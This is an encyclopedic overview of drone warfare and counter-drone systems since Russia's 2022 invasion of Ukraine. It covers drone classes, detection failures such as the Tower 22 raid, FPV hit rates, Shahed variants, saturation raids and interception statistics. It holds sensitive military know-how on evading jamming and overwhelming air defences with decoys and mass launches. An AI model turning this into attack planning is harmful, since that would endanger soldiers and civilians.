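# Drone warfare and counter-drone systems since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine

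## What counts as a drone and how defence against one works

Drones, aircraft that fly without a crew on board, have become one of the main weapons of the war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Both armies use small drones to watch the front line and attack soldiers and vehicles there, and larger ones to hit power stations, railways and cities hundreds of kilometres away. Both have had to build counter-drone systems, which combine sensors, software and weapons to detect, track, identify and stop drones. American and allied forces in the Middle East now also face the Iranian drones on which Russia based the long-range drones it builds.

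### The kinds of drone

The US military defines an unmanned aircraft as one that "does not carry a human operator" and can fly with or without remote control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a short guide for Congress. That covers both a shop-bought camera quadcopter and the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone that needs a runway. The Pentagon therefore sorts drones into five groups by weight, altitude and speed, and it chose the dividing lines partly to match civil aviation rules.

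The groups are of limited use to someone under attack. Group 3 runs from 25 to 600 kilograms, so it includes both the Orlan-10, a Russian reconnaissance drone, and the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed drone that explodes on its target. In *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Watling and Bronk (2024) call the scheme operationally unhelpful and instead ask what job a drone is doing and how it navigates.

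Reconnaissance drones carry cameras. A quadcopter can hover over a trench, while a fixed-wing type such as the Orlan-10, whose long, narrow wings suit slow, efficient flight, can look far behind the front. In August 2023 Watling and Bronk observed, through Ukrainian systems, between 1,000 and 1,300 Russian reconnaissance drones a day over Ukrainian positions, some as far back as Kyiv. These drones find targets for artillery and missiles to strike, but do no damage themselves.

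FPV ("first-person view") drones are small machines that a pilot steers into a target by watching the camera feed. Loitering munitions can circle for a while before they dive. Russia's Lancet, the best known of these in this war, has a missile-like body with several sets of control surfaces in place of ordinary wings. This design makes it quick and agile but adds drag, which shortens its range.

One-way attack drones carry a warhead over a long distance and destroy themselves when they strike. The Shahed family, which Russia builds under the name Geran, dominates this class. Its triangular wing provides enough lift for fuel and a heavy warhead but creates more drag in cruise. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US military uses "loitering munition" and "one-way attack drone" interchangeably. Defenders have reason to distinguish them, however, because the operator of a Lancet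 loitering munition can still choose between targets during flight, while a basic Shahed flies to a point programmed before launch.

The table compares the classes. Its Shahed figures come from *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security in Washington. The FPV range comes from *Counter-UAS*, by the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems. According to the same source, FPV drones reach farther when a larger drone carries them part of the way.

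| Class | Example | Range | Speed | Load | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance drone | DJI Mavic 3 | A few kilometres | Slow; can hover | Camera | Pilot, by radio |
| Fixed-wing reconnaissance drone | Orlan-10 | Far behind the front | Slow cruise | Cameras and other sensors | Programmed route, with a radio link for the pictures |
| FPV drone | Many small types | Up to about 20 km | Fast over short distances | Small explosive charge | Pilot watching live video |
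| Loitering munition | Lancet | Tens of kilometres | Fast, with some time to circle | Small warhead | Operator picks the target on camera |
| One-way attack drone, light | Shahed-101 | About 1,400 km | About 120 km/h | About 8 kg | Programmed route |
| One-way attack drone, heavy | Shahed-136 | About 2,600 km | About 185 km/h | 18 to 41 kg | Programmed route |

A drone's guidance matters most to the defender because it determines what will stop the drone. Jamming, which drowns a radio or satellite-navigation signal in noise, works only against a drone that needs the signal. Guidance also helps the defender identify the drone. Watling and Bronk offer rough rules for doing so: a drone that transmits steadily is probably on reconnaissance if it hovers or flies at medium altitude, but probably an FPV drone heading for a target if it flies a fixed course at low level; one that flies fast and straight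 with few transmissions is probably a one-way attack drone.

### Why existing air defences coped badly

In 2022, most armies had air defences designed to stop fast aircraft and missiles. Their radars use the Doppler shift in the echo to measure how quickly an object is approaching or receding, and filter out slow objects because nearly all of them are birds, road traffic or other clutter. This filter also removes small drones. Crews can set it to let slower objects through, but Watling and Bronk, who watched such crews at work, report that the display then fills with false returns and the workload rises.

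Low-flying drones are even harder to detect because hills, buildings and the curve of the earth block radar. Some of the drones that Iran-backed militias sent against American bases in 2023 and 2024 flew less than 30 metres above the ground. Radars that detect drones only at short range have to be placed close together, and armies cannot afford enough of them to cover a whole front.

The weapons, like the radars, were poorly suited to drones. Shoulder-fired missiles home in on heat, and small electric motors give off little. The larger Iranian designs fell into a gap that Pettyjohn and Campbell describe. They were too big for portable weapons to stop reliably, but too small and cheap to justify a long-range missile that might cost many times as much as the drone. Because drones are cheap, an attacker can also send several at once, or one wave after another, until the defender has nothing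 left to fire.

Large drones do not pose this problem. Watling and Bronk exclude the Reaper and similar drones from their study because ordinary air defences can find them and they are worth the price of a missile. Houthi forces in Yemen, for example, shot down at least a dozen Reapers. The difficulty therefore comes from a drone's size, height, speed and price, and has little to do with the absence of a pilot.

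### Five steps, and a raid that got through

Every defence against a drone follows the same sequence, which soldiers call a kill chain. Defenders must detect an object in the air, track its course and speed, identify it as a hostile drone, decide what to do about it, and then defeat it by destroying it, disabling it or pushing it off course. Every step has to work for the defence to succeed. If each of the five worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about 59% of the time. The names and order of the steps vary, and Pettyjohn and Campbell add a final check on whether the shot worked, because a drone can keep flying after it is hit. In October 2023, defenders at al-Asad airbase in Iraq hit a drone that flew on, damaged, into a hangar.

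The attack on Tower 22 shows the chain failing. Tower 22 was a small American outpost in Jordan, near the borders of Syria and Iraq, with about 350 troops. The Washington Post (2025) reconstructed the night of 28 January 2024 from the Army's investigation. Shortly after 4 a.m. the base received a warning that a militia-linked Telegram channel had posted plans for a drone attack. At 5:30 the watch team was following an American drone coming in to land. A minute later the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. At 5:35 a Shahed-101 hit the living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70.

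The equipment detected the object and showed it on screen for about four minutes. The crew did not track it because they and the base's powerful camera were both following the friendly drone. Nor did they identify it. The radar could not classify the object, and the crew dismissed the mark as too distant, too slow or, in the investigators' words quoted by Pettyjohn and Campbell, "possibly birds or trash". Nobody then made a decision, even the simple one to order everyone into the bunkers. An enlisted soldier was running the shift in place of an officer, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions".

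Tower 22 was already poorly equipped for the last step. It had only electronic systems for disabling or diverting drones, and four months earlier the regional command had refused its request for a weapon that could shoot them down. The militias' Iranian-made drones flew programmed routes by inertial navigation, which uses onboard motion sensors and needs no outside signal, so jamming had no effect on them. A quicker crew might therefore have saved lives by sounding the alarm, but might still not have stopped the drone. Later that morning another drone approached, and an air defence system at al-Tanf, an American base 21 kilometres away in Syria, shot it down.

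Accounts of the raid differ. According to early reports, which Watling and Bronk repeat, the defenders mistook the attacking drone for the returning American one. A later RUSI commentary, *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK*, mentions a radar that was reportedly not working and interceptors on site. The Post's version deserves more weight because it is based on the investigation file, although the Army withheld more than half of the file's 4,500 pages.

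In other raids, defences have failed at other stages. Detection may be failing against the newest Russian drones. *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (Vivdych, 2026) reports an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that some of them approach too quietly for part of Ukraine's network of microphones to detect.

Counter-drone defences can also mistake friendly equipment for enemy drones. Watling and Bronk saw a counter-drone system classify every soldier's radio as a drone during an exercise and shut down the squadron's communications. Ukrainian air defenders told them that friendly fire causes a large proportion of each side's losses of larger drones.

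A drone hit the base at al-Tanf in October 2023 because the decision to fire took too long. The rules required the crew to confirm the drone by sight first. An American brigade guarding eight bases in the region then adopted a looser rule, which counted an object as hostile if it flew towards a base through airspace closed to American aircraft, at the height and speed of a known enemy drone. The brigade shot down 93 of about 115 drones between October 2023 and February 2024. The looser rule only partly explains this success, since the drones mostly came singly or in pairs and the brigade had trained hard for them. The rule presumably also raises the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft.

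In autumn 2026, air defence crews in Kyiv could track jet-powered drones but struggled to shoot them down. Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses* describes a gun crew that sees a jet-powered Shahed on its tablet, then looks up to find it already out of range of its heavy machine guns. "They're moving so fast that we can't get a proper lock on them," the commander, Volodymyr Serdiuk, said. Altitude makes them even harder to hit. The newest versions can fly at 7 to 10 kilometres, according to Ukrainian member of parliament Serhiy Rakhmanin, quoted in NV's *Russian jet Shaheds fly too high for short-range air defenses* (2026). Ukraine still stops most of them. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian General Staff claimed to have stopped 77% in one week in late November, compared with 91% of other drones.

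Defenders must act quickly at every step, because they have only as long as the drone takes to cross their detection range. Most radars at the American bases reached about 6.4 kilometres. A Shahed-136 covers that in roughly two minutes, and a drone flying at 400 km/h in less than one. Al-Asad had radars that reached 19 kilometres, which gives six minutes against a Shahed. Pettyjohn and Campbell think this partly explains how the base stopped 39 drones in a row.

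### From Mosul to the jet-powered Shahed

Armies had warning of this before 2022. In October 2016 an Islamic State drone with a hidden explosive killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. This was the group's first killing by drone, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy. By January 2017 the group was publicising film of quadcopters dropping munitions, and during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul it launched more than 120 drone attacks in two days. A soldier who fought there wrote in War on the Rocks that planners of the assault on the west of the city had not expected much of a drone threat, and that for a few days Islamic State controlled the air beneath the coalition's aircraft. An Iranian drone fired on American troops in Syria in 2017, and an F-15 fighter shot down another.

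The United States responded by adapting jammers used against roadside bombs, and in 2017 it began work on a dedicated Army counter-drone system. By 2018 it had also sent experimental interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight, to Syria. Pettyjohn and Campbell find that spending on all systems usable against drones passed $11 billion in 2018, but much of it went to large missiles for older tasks. A joint office set up in 2020 assessed 40 counter-drone technologies and endorsed eight. The attacks then eased, and spending dipped until Russia invaded Ukraine.

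The war itself has gone through these phases:

- Early 2022: Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, a large drone that drops guided bombs and flies home, destroyed Russian vehicles and missile launchers until Russian air defences recovered their footing.
- Autumn 2022: Russia began its Shahed raids, and Ukraine improvised a defence from mobile-phone microphones and gun trucks, some with antique Maxim machine guns.
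- From 2023: both armies used FPV drones in mass along the front.
- From 2024: fibre-optic drones, which a pilot controls through a thin cable that unwinds in flight, gave both sides a weapon with no radio link to jam.
- 2025 and 2026: Ukraine put interceptor drones into service at scale, and American forces adopted one type, Merops, against Iranian drones.
- From summer 2026: Russia turned to jet-powered Shaheds, firing about 300 in June and 1,500 in July by the count of a Ukrainian presidential adviser in Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026); in one overnight raid at the start of December they made up 52 of 77 drones, as Vivdych (2026), in *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*, reported.

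## Small attack drones at the front

Most small attack drones at the front are FPV drones. The usual type is a square frame, 18 to 30 centimetres across, with a propeller at each corner. It carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive and flies only once. Both armies also fly larger bomber drones, mostly at night. These drop munitions and return for another load.

### From target to strike

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes how such a strike works and where it goes wrong. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on the team's flights.

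A strike usually starts with a reconnaissance drone, which finds a vehicle, a dugout or a few soldiers and keeps them in view. Commanders then ask an FPV team to attack. The pilot wears goggles that show the picture from the drone's camera. The drones Jajcay's team flew had no compass, satellite navigation or inertial navigation, which kept their price down but meant the pilot had to know the terrain. A navigator, who could see the pictures from both drones, talked the pilot towards the target. The reconnaissance drone stays overhead to film the result, so commanders know whether to attack again. In the best conditions the team needed about 15 minutes from request to impact, while a good mortar crew needs less than five.

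The weak point of an FPV drone is its radio link to the pilot, who may sit 10 kilometres away. As the drone descends, hills and buildings block more of the signal. Sometimes the pilot can only point the drone at the target and let it coast, which makes it much less likely to hit something as small as a doorway. A second drone hovering along the route can relay the signal. Relays, carrier drones and fibre-optic cable have together extended the range of FPV drones to about 20 kilometres in many sectors, according to Inside Unmanned Systems.

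### How often they hit

Jajcay counted a sortie as a success only if the drone reached the right target, hit it and exploded. By that standard 43% of his team's sorties succeeded. His account gives these shares:

| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to Russian jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | About 10% |
| Lost to interference from another drone | At least 3% |
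| Lost to Ukrainian jamming, without warning | About 3% |

Dead batteries and crashes into trees or power lines, which he mentions without numbers, presumably account for most of the remaining tenth or so of the sorties. About a quarter of the drones never took off because the team found a fault while preparing them.

The success rate drops to between 20% and 30% if it includes the missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming. This implies that the team turned down between a third and a half of all requests. Few of its drones had cameras that worked in the dark, and winter nights in Ukraine last 14 hours. Mortars or dropped munitions had already hit most of its targets. Fewer than one sortie in ten achieved something that only an FPV drone could have done. These records cover one team in one sector, and its commanders sometimes insisted on flights into known jamming,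 so other units may have done considerably better.

*Game of drones* (2025), a commentary from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, reports that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, yet 60 to 80% of FPV strikes still fail to destroy the target. A drone can hit a tank without destroying it, which may explain part of the apparent conflict. The figures also come from different sources, with the accuracy figures taken from a magazine article about Ukrainian drone start-ups and the failure rate apparently from a February 2025 RUSI study by Watling and Reynolds.

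Ukraine's strike claims and OSW's production forecast suggest roughly one hit for every four FPV drones built in 2025, close to Jajcay's lower figure. Ukraine claimed 819,737 drone strikes on Russian targets that year, according to Army Technology (2026). Ukrinform's *Over 66,000 enemy targets in September* reported that one-way drones made 39,200 of the 66,500 hits claimed for September 2025. If that proportion held all year, one-way drones made about 480,000 hits. OSW expected Ukraine to build just over 2 million FPV drones in 2025. The Australian Army Research Centre puts FPV production at 4.5 million, which would mean one hit for every nine drones, but OSW gives that number for drones of every type. The estimate depends on Ukraine's claims and does not account for drones still in storage.

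Claimed hits rose steeply in 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said Ukrainian drones had hit more than 800,000 targets between the start of the year and 22 June (quoted in Oliynyk, 2026, *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far*). That is almost as many as in the whole of 2025. Without a count of launches over the same period, the total cannot show whether the drones became more accurate or Ukraine flew more of them.

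### The strip along the front

In February 2025 Ukraine grouped five of its best drone units into a "Drone Line" to create a "kill zone" 10 to 15 kilometres deep, in which drones would stop all Russian activity. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that by that autumn Ukraine could systematically attack Russian forces within a belt of about 30 kilometres. Russia copied the tactics, so Ukrainian troops face a similar belt on their own side.

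The danger varies widely across this belt. According to Ukrainian military statistics for 2025, which Watling reviewed, most FPV kills occurred within 3 kilometres either side of the forward Ukrainian positions. Both armies hunt drone pilots, and pilots forced to launch from farther back cannot reach as far beyond the line. Deeper in the belt, reconnaissance drones still find targets for artillery and heavier drones.

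Tanks have become rare near the front. Between 1 and 24 August 2025, Ukrainian reconnaissance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front, compared with 470 on its southern part alone in May 2023. Russia later brought more of them back, but for planned attacks rather than routine use.

Russian infantry now advances in groups of two to five. A command post follows each group by drone and directs it by radio to a hiding place close to the Ukrainian positions. Once enough soldiers have gathered and bad weather hampers Ukrainian drones, others follow on motorbikes and buggies, and sometimes in armoured vehicles. The more proficient Ukrainian units have also changed their drills and work in sections of seven, with a commander and two teams of three. One soldier in each team watches the sky, even while the other two clear a trench. On the defensive, two or three soldiers share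 a roofed position.

Ukrainian military sources told OSW that about a dozen drone operators can hold several kilometres of front that once needed dozens of soldiers in trenches, which matters a great deal to an army short of recruits. Watling, however, finds that Ukraine has used drones to make up for missing infantry, and that the resulting thin line lets Russian infiltrators through. Both can be true, since drones help a small force hold a long line but will not catch every pair of soldiers walking through it.

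Supplying the forward positions has become as hard as holding them. Vehicles on a road are easier to hit than troops in a dugout, so both armies concentrate their drone attacks on the roads. In July 2025 a Ukrainian soldier near Pokrovsk said that Russian drones were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway, according to the Institute for the Study of War. His unit had to carry its supplies in on foot.

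Ground robots have taken over much of this work. Units keep them 2 to 5 kilometres behind the forward positions, while their drivers sit far to the rear. A driver can steer a robot moving at 12 to 15 km/h despite a two-second video delay, which would probably make an FPV drone crash. Robots carry the heavy loads, and bomber drones bring food and water. Most Ukrainian units also prefer robots for evacuating the wounded, usually at night. The medical post is often more than 7 kilometres back, and the journey commonly takes two or three hours after the robot reaches the pick-up point, not counting the wait for darkness.

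### Nets, cages and shotguns

Much of the protection against FPV drones is simple. Ukrainian supply troops hang nets over important roads so vehicles can drive along them quickly. The mesh can tangle a drone's propellers or set off its charge before it reaches the vehicle. Artillery crews dig each gun into a line of trees behind mesh screens, which they open only to fire. They check for drones first and rarely fire more than ten rounds at a time. Watling considers guns handled this way highly survivable.

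Crews also fit cages and screens to tanks. Russia's "turtle tanks" carry so much of this covering that the turret can barely turn, and Ukrainian soldiers think the design does more harm than good. They hang the protection from the turret so it can still rotate. A well-protected vehicle can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage. One Ukrainian platoon kept four captured Russian tanks in service for more than a year, even though drones hit them two to 12 times per operation. Commanders therefore value tanks they can recover and repair quickly, and many find Western models too heavy for this.

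A shotgun is a last resort for soldiers on foot. Its spread of pellets is more likely than a single bullet to hit a small drone at close range, but the soldier has to notice the drone in time and has only a second or two to fire.

It is hard to say how many drones these defences stop. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces also "neutralized" more than 43,000 tactical drones that month, or about 1,400 a day. The ministry counts 1,104 reconnaissance drones and 809 Lancets separately, so most of the 43,000 were presumably FPV drones and small quadcopters. It does not define "neutralized", but it lists electronic warfare among the means of defence, so the total probably includes jammed drones as well as those shot down. The total may also include some drones that crashed for other reasons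 while a jammer was running, since Jajcay's records show that FPV drones often fail without enemy interference. The figure gives some idea of how many drones Russia flies, but it is a poor measure of how well the defences work because nobody knows how many drones got through.

### Soldiers and civilians hit

Ukrainian officials credit drones with a growing share of Russian losses. They said drones destroyed 80% of the people, vehicles and equipment that Ukrainian forces targeted in 2025, according to Osborne's *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*. In June 2026 Fedorov attributed over 90% of Russian losses to drones. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* reported that the share was about 95% of losses along the front line by the end of July. In September, after leaving the ministry, he attributed 95% of battlefield strikes to drones,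 according to Thomas (2026) in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*.

Drones' share of strikes does not measure their share of losses. Ukrainian drone units also have a reason to overcount kills, because they earn points for them. Watling reports that, by Ukrainian analysts' assessment, drones destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as Ukraine publicly claimed, since Russian crews recovered and repaired many of the damaged guns. It is also unclear which weapon should get the credit when a mortar hits a target first and an FPV drone finishes it off.

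Estimates of casualties are somewhat lower. OSW, relying on a New York Times report from March 2025, attributes 70 to 80% of Russian dead and wounded to drones. Jajcay thought the common figure of 60 to 70% for the whole war "probably broadly accurate". Evidence about Ukrainian casualties is more limited. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare, said FPV attacks on roads had caused 70% of the injuries at one medical facility near Pokrovsk, though these included injuries to civilians. A reasonable estimate for 2025 is that drones caused between two-thirds and four-fifths of military casualties. The share may well have risen since, but the 95% figure depends on Fedorov's statement.

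According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Over 800,000 Russian Military Targets* (2026), the 800,000 drone hits claimed for the first half of 2026 caused an estimated 167,000 Russian casualties. That is about one casualty for every five hits.

The civilian figures are firmer because UN monitors verify each case. By the end of April 2025, they had recorded at least 395 deaths and 2,635 injuries from short-range drones since the full-scale invasion began (UN News, *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines*, 2025). In the first half of 2026 alone, these drones killed 418 civilians and injured 2,437, up from 218 and 1,511 a year earlier (Reuters, *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks*, 2026). June was the worst month, with 89 killed and 588 injured (UN News, 2026).

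By October the toll had fallen to 68 killed and 380 injured, 19% of all civilian casualties that month, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). A local ceasefire near Kherson may have contributed to the fall. Up to April 2025, 89% of the casualties were in Ukrainian-held territory. But the monitors cannot enter Russian-occupied areas and have been unable to verify most of the casualties that Russian authorities report there.

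### The dispute over a revolution in warfare

Some officers compare the FPV drone to the musket, and some of its supporters in Silicon Valley expect drones to replace artillery. The Australian Army Research Centre sees a fundamental shift in the use of drones, from only observing the battlefield to killing.

Two well-known works argue against the idea of a drone revolution. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara and four co-authors, argued that drones neither give attackers a lasting advantage nor make close combat unnecessary, because defenders learn to hide from them and shoot them down. *Back in the Trenches* (2023), by the American political scientist Stephen Biddle, argued more broadly that the fighting in Ukraine resembled earlier wars more than it differed from them, and that the outcome still depended heavily on how well troops dispersed, took cover and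 combined their weapons. Both works appeared before FPV drones dominated the front.

Armies have adapted to small attack drones by dispersing their infantry, digging in their guns, covering their roads and learning to repair tanks that drones have hit. But they have lost much of their ability to attack, because they can move only a few soldiers at a time, mostly in the dark or in bad weather.

The sceptics' case for artillery holds up less well, because drones now cause most of the casualties, which neither work led readers to expect. Guns remain essential, since they fire in fog and through jamming and can collapse positions that an FPV drone would barely damage. Jajcay could not remember his team ever hitting a target beyond the range of mortars. Fedorov himself has said that the battlefield needs an "orchestra" of weapons, according to Freedom's *Fedorov*.

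Shortages of shells and soldiers may explain why Ukraine relies on drones, but they do not explain why Russia does. An article in Small Wars Journal calls drones a stopgap for many smaller countries, and senior officers in Ukrainian drone regiments told Watling that they use FPV drones very inefficiently because they have nothing else. Russia has more artillery than Ukraine, yet its drone force has passed 100,000 people, according to Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, in the Kyiv Independent.

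The movement of the front supports the claim that drones do not favour the attacker. Russia gained about 2,400 square kilometres between 20 May and 20 November 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 8, 2026* (2026). In the six months to 8 September 2026 it lost a net 195 square kilometres, or gained 361 if the count includes ground that its soldiers had only infiltrated. Other conditions also changed. In February 2026 Russian units lost access to Starlink, the satellite internet service they had been using, which weakened their communications. An analyst featured in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* gives drones part of the credit for Ukraine's improvement but attributes much more of it to better cooperation between drones, infantry and artillery.

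Biddle's emphasis on skilled troops also has some support. Ukraine's separate drone branch has 2.5% of the country's military personnel but accounts for 35% of the targets hit, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*, although it may also get more and better drones than other units. Ukrainian officers told Watling that successful assaults that carefully combine drones, jamming, artillery, armour and infantry lose 5 to 10% of the force, depending on the terrain, while failed assaults without this preparation lose up to 50%. These figures come from just two commanders and compare successes with failures, so they probably overstate the method's effect.

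## Long-range attack drones and mass raids

Russia relies mainly on the Shahed for strikes behind the front. It first used the drone in September 2022, began large raids that October and started mass-producing its own version, the Geran-2, in July 2023, according to a Ukrainian weapons-testing officer in the Odessa Journal. According to an early assessment in Kyiv Post, the Shahed's warhead was probably too small for the job Russia wanted it to do, but Russia has since made up for this by launching the drones in large numbers.

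### How a Shahed reaches its target

A crew programs the route and launches the drone from a rail, which can be mounted on a truck. A small rocket pushes it into the air and drops away, and a piston engine then turns a propeller at the tail. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026) describes a 200-kilogram aircraft that flies at 180 km/h about 100 metres above the ground and carries a 50-kilogram warhead. The warhead figure is slightly higher than those usually given for the Iranian original.

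A basic Shahed finds its position from navigation satellites. If jamming blocks their signals, it relies on inertial navigation, in which small errors build up, so it may miss. It has no pilot to correct its aim and can only attack fixed targets, such as a transformer or a block of flats.

Russia launches raids from several directions, so Ukraine has to spread its defences widely. *Drone Saturation*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, names Primorsko-Akhtarsk, on the Sea of Azov, as the main launch site. Others are in Crimea and in the Kursk, Bryansk and Oryol regions.

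### What Russia changed

To keep satellite navigation working, Russia fits its drones with multi-element antennas, which can weaken a signal from the jammer's direction while still receiving the satellites. By late 2025 some had 16 elements, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026), published by the Institute for Science and International Security. CSIS lists these antennas among the Chinese parts on which Russian production depends.

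More Shaheds also carry cameras and radio modems, so an operator can change their course and steer them around defences. This takes special equipment and trained operators, which Anokhin thinks may have limited the number of launches. According to LB.ua (2026), the newer Geran-4 can carry mesh modems, which let drones pass signals to one another. Russia has also varied the drones' weapons. Kasapoglu's *Ukraine Military Situation Report* lists thermobaric warheads, cluster munitions and air-to-air missiles, the last of which threaten the aircraft that hunt Shaheds.

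Some Shaheds now fly too high for machine guns to reach, though this makes them easier to detect by radar. One Ukrainian interceptor crew described to United24 Media jet-powered Shaheds flying at altitudes of up to five kilometres, and the newest can fly higher.

Many of the drones in a raid are decoys, such as the Gerbera and Parodiya. They distract air-defence crews and use up ammunition, and some carry a reconnaissance camera or a small explosive charge. Clément Molin, an open-source analyst, put their share at 30 to 40% in Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026). Anokhin's figures for late 2025 also come to about 40%, although the share can fall to 20% in smaller, targeted raids.

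The most important change in the Geran-3 is its Chinese turbojet, which is fitted to the Geran-2's airframe. Ukrainian military intelligence puts its speed at 300 to 370 km/h and its range at up to 1,000 kilometres, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says*. CSIS gives 550 to 600 km/h and 2,500 kilometres. The lower speed may be for cruising and the higher one a maximum, but that would not explain the difference in range.

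Earlier jet models proved structurally weak at high speed and in sharp turns. The Geran-4, which entered combat in May 2026, has a sturdier airframe and reaches 500 km/h, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Releases Data on Russia's New 'Geran-4' Jet Drone*. Ukrinform's *Russians attack Ukraine with Geran-5 combat drones for first time* reports that the Geran-5 carries a 90-kilogram warhead about 1,000 kilometres and resembles Iran's Karrar drone. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 2, 2026* gives a top speed of 600 km/h for jet-powered Shaheds in general. A drone at that speed covers 300 kilometres in half an hour, while a propeller-driven Shahed needs an hour and 40 minutes.

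Ukrainian intelligence says Russia introduced the Geran-4 to counter interceptor drones, which had become good at catching the slower models. Russia launched 180 jet-powered Shaheds in 2025 and 1,400 between January and mid-June 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones*. In *A war of drones*, Texty, a Ukrainian data-journalism site, blames Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to foresee the jump in launches from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July.

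### Why drones arrive together

Sending many drones at once, or saturation, exploits the fact that a defence can deal with only so many targets at a time. Radar operators have to sort real drones from decoys, each gun or interceptor crew can usually attack only one target at a time, and crews need time to reload. Suppose that a city's defences can engage 100 drones an hour and stop 90% of those they engage:

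| Raid | Engaged | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 drones in one hour | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| 200 drones in one hour | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| 200 drones spread evenly over two hours | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| The same two-hour raid, with ammunition for only 150 engagements | 150 | 135 | 65 |

The one-hour raid of 200 has two and a half times as many drones as the raid of 80, but almost 14 times as many get through. If 80 of the 200 are decoys and the crews cannot tell them from armed drones, about 66 armed drones get through, compared with 30 if the crews could recognise and ignore the decoys.

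Real raids can be even more concentrated. Welsch reports in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, a monthly analysis based on a database of Russian air attacks, that up to 50 drones sometimes arrive over the Black Sea within 30 seconds. Anokhin found that raids of more than 400 drones usually included missiles, and argues that the drones in these raids mainly served to exhaust the defences so that the far more expensive missiles could get through.

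Yet large raids have generally had the lowest hit rates. In 2025 the share of drones that hit fell to about 5% in some of the biggest attacks, but reached 40 to 50% on some days with only 100 to 200 launches. This is partly because big raids often go deep into Ukraine, past many layers of defence, while smaller ones often strike cities near the front or the border. Large raids also contain more decoys, which lowers the hit rate by itself. In May 2026 Welsch again found that saturation brought Russia no greater success than smaller, scattered attacks.

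Mass raids are still useful to Russia because, even at a constant hit rate, twice as many launches mean twice as many hits. By CSIS's count, Shaheds were hitting about 110 targets a week at the height of the increase in early 2025, nearly ten times the previous year's average. The raids also keep people awake and force defenders to use up ammunition. Russia has reportedly tried to keep the air-raid alert in the Kharkiv area going around the clock by sending just one or two drones at a time.

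### Launches, interceptions and hits

Russia launched an average of about 130 Shaheds a week before September 2024, according to CSIS, and more than 1,000 a week by March 2025. The yearly total of long-range drones rose from 13,300 in 2024 to 54,538 in 2025. The 2024 figure is from Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's "counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%"*.

The April 2026 figures come from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that helps publish Welsch's monitor, and the interception rates for June and July 2026 come from Quwa's *Ukrainian Defence News*. The November figures come from *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a newsletter that compiles the two sides' daily reports. Some percentages below are calculated from the sources' totals.

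| Period | Launched | Interception rate | Share that hit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to August 2024 | About 130 a week | No figure | No figure | CSIS |
| 2024 | 13,300 | No figure | No figure | Unmanned Airspace |
| February 2025 | 3,904 | 97% | 3% | Anokhin |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 81% | 19% | Anokhin |
| All of 2025 | 54,538 | 87% | 13% | Anokhin |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 89% | 9% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
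| May 2026 | 7,503 | 91.5% | 6% | Welsch |
| June 2026 | No figure | About 92% | No figure | Quwa |
| July 2026 | No figure | About 87% | No figure | Quwa |
| October 2026 | 6,158 | 84% | No figure | Critical Threats |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | 82% | No figure | Owl Insight |

Launches peaked in May 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry put that month's total even higher, at 8,150, with almost 92% stopped, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian air defence intercepted almost 92% of drones during large-scale attacks* (2026). Welsch counted 634 drones that got past the defences in May, down from 1,077 in October 2025, even though Russia launched far more. He credits the drop to better coordination and the new interceptor drones. About a quarter of the 634 missed their targets.

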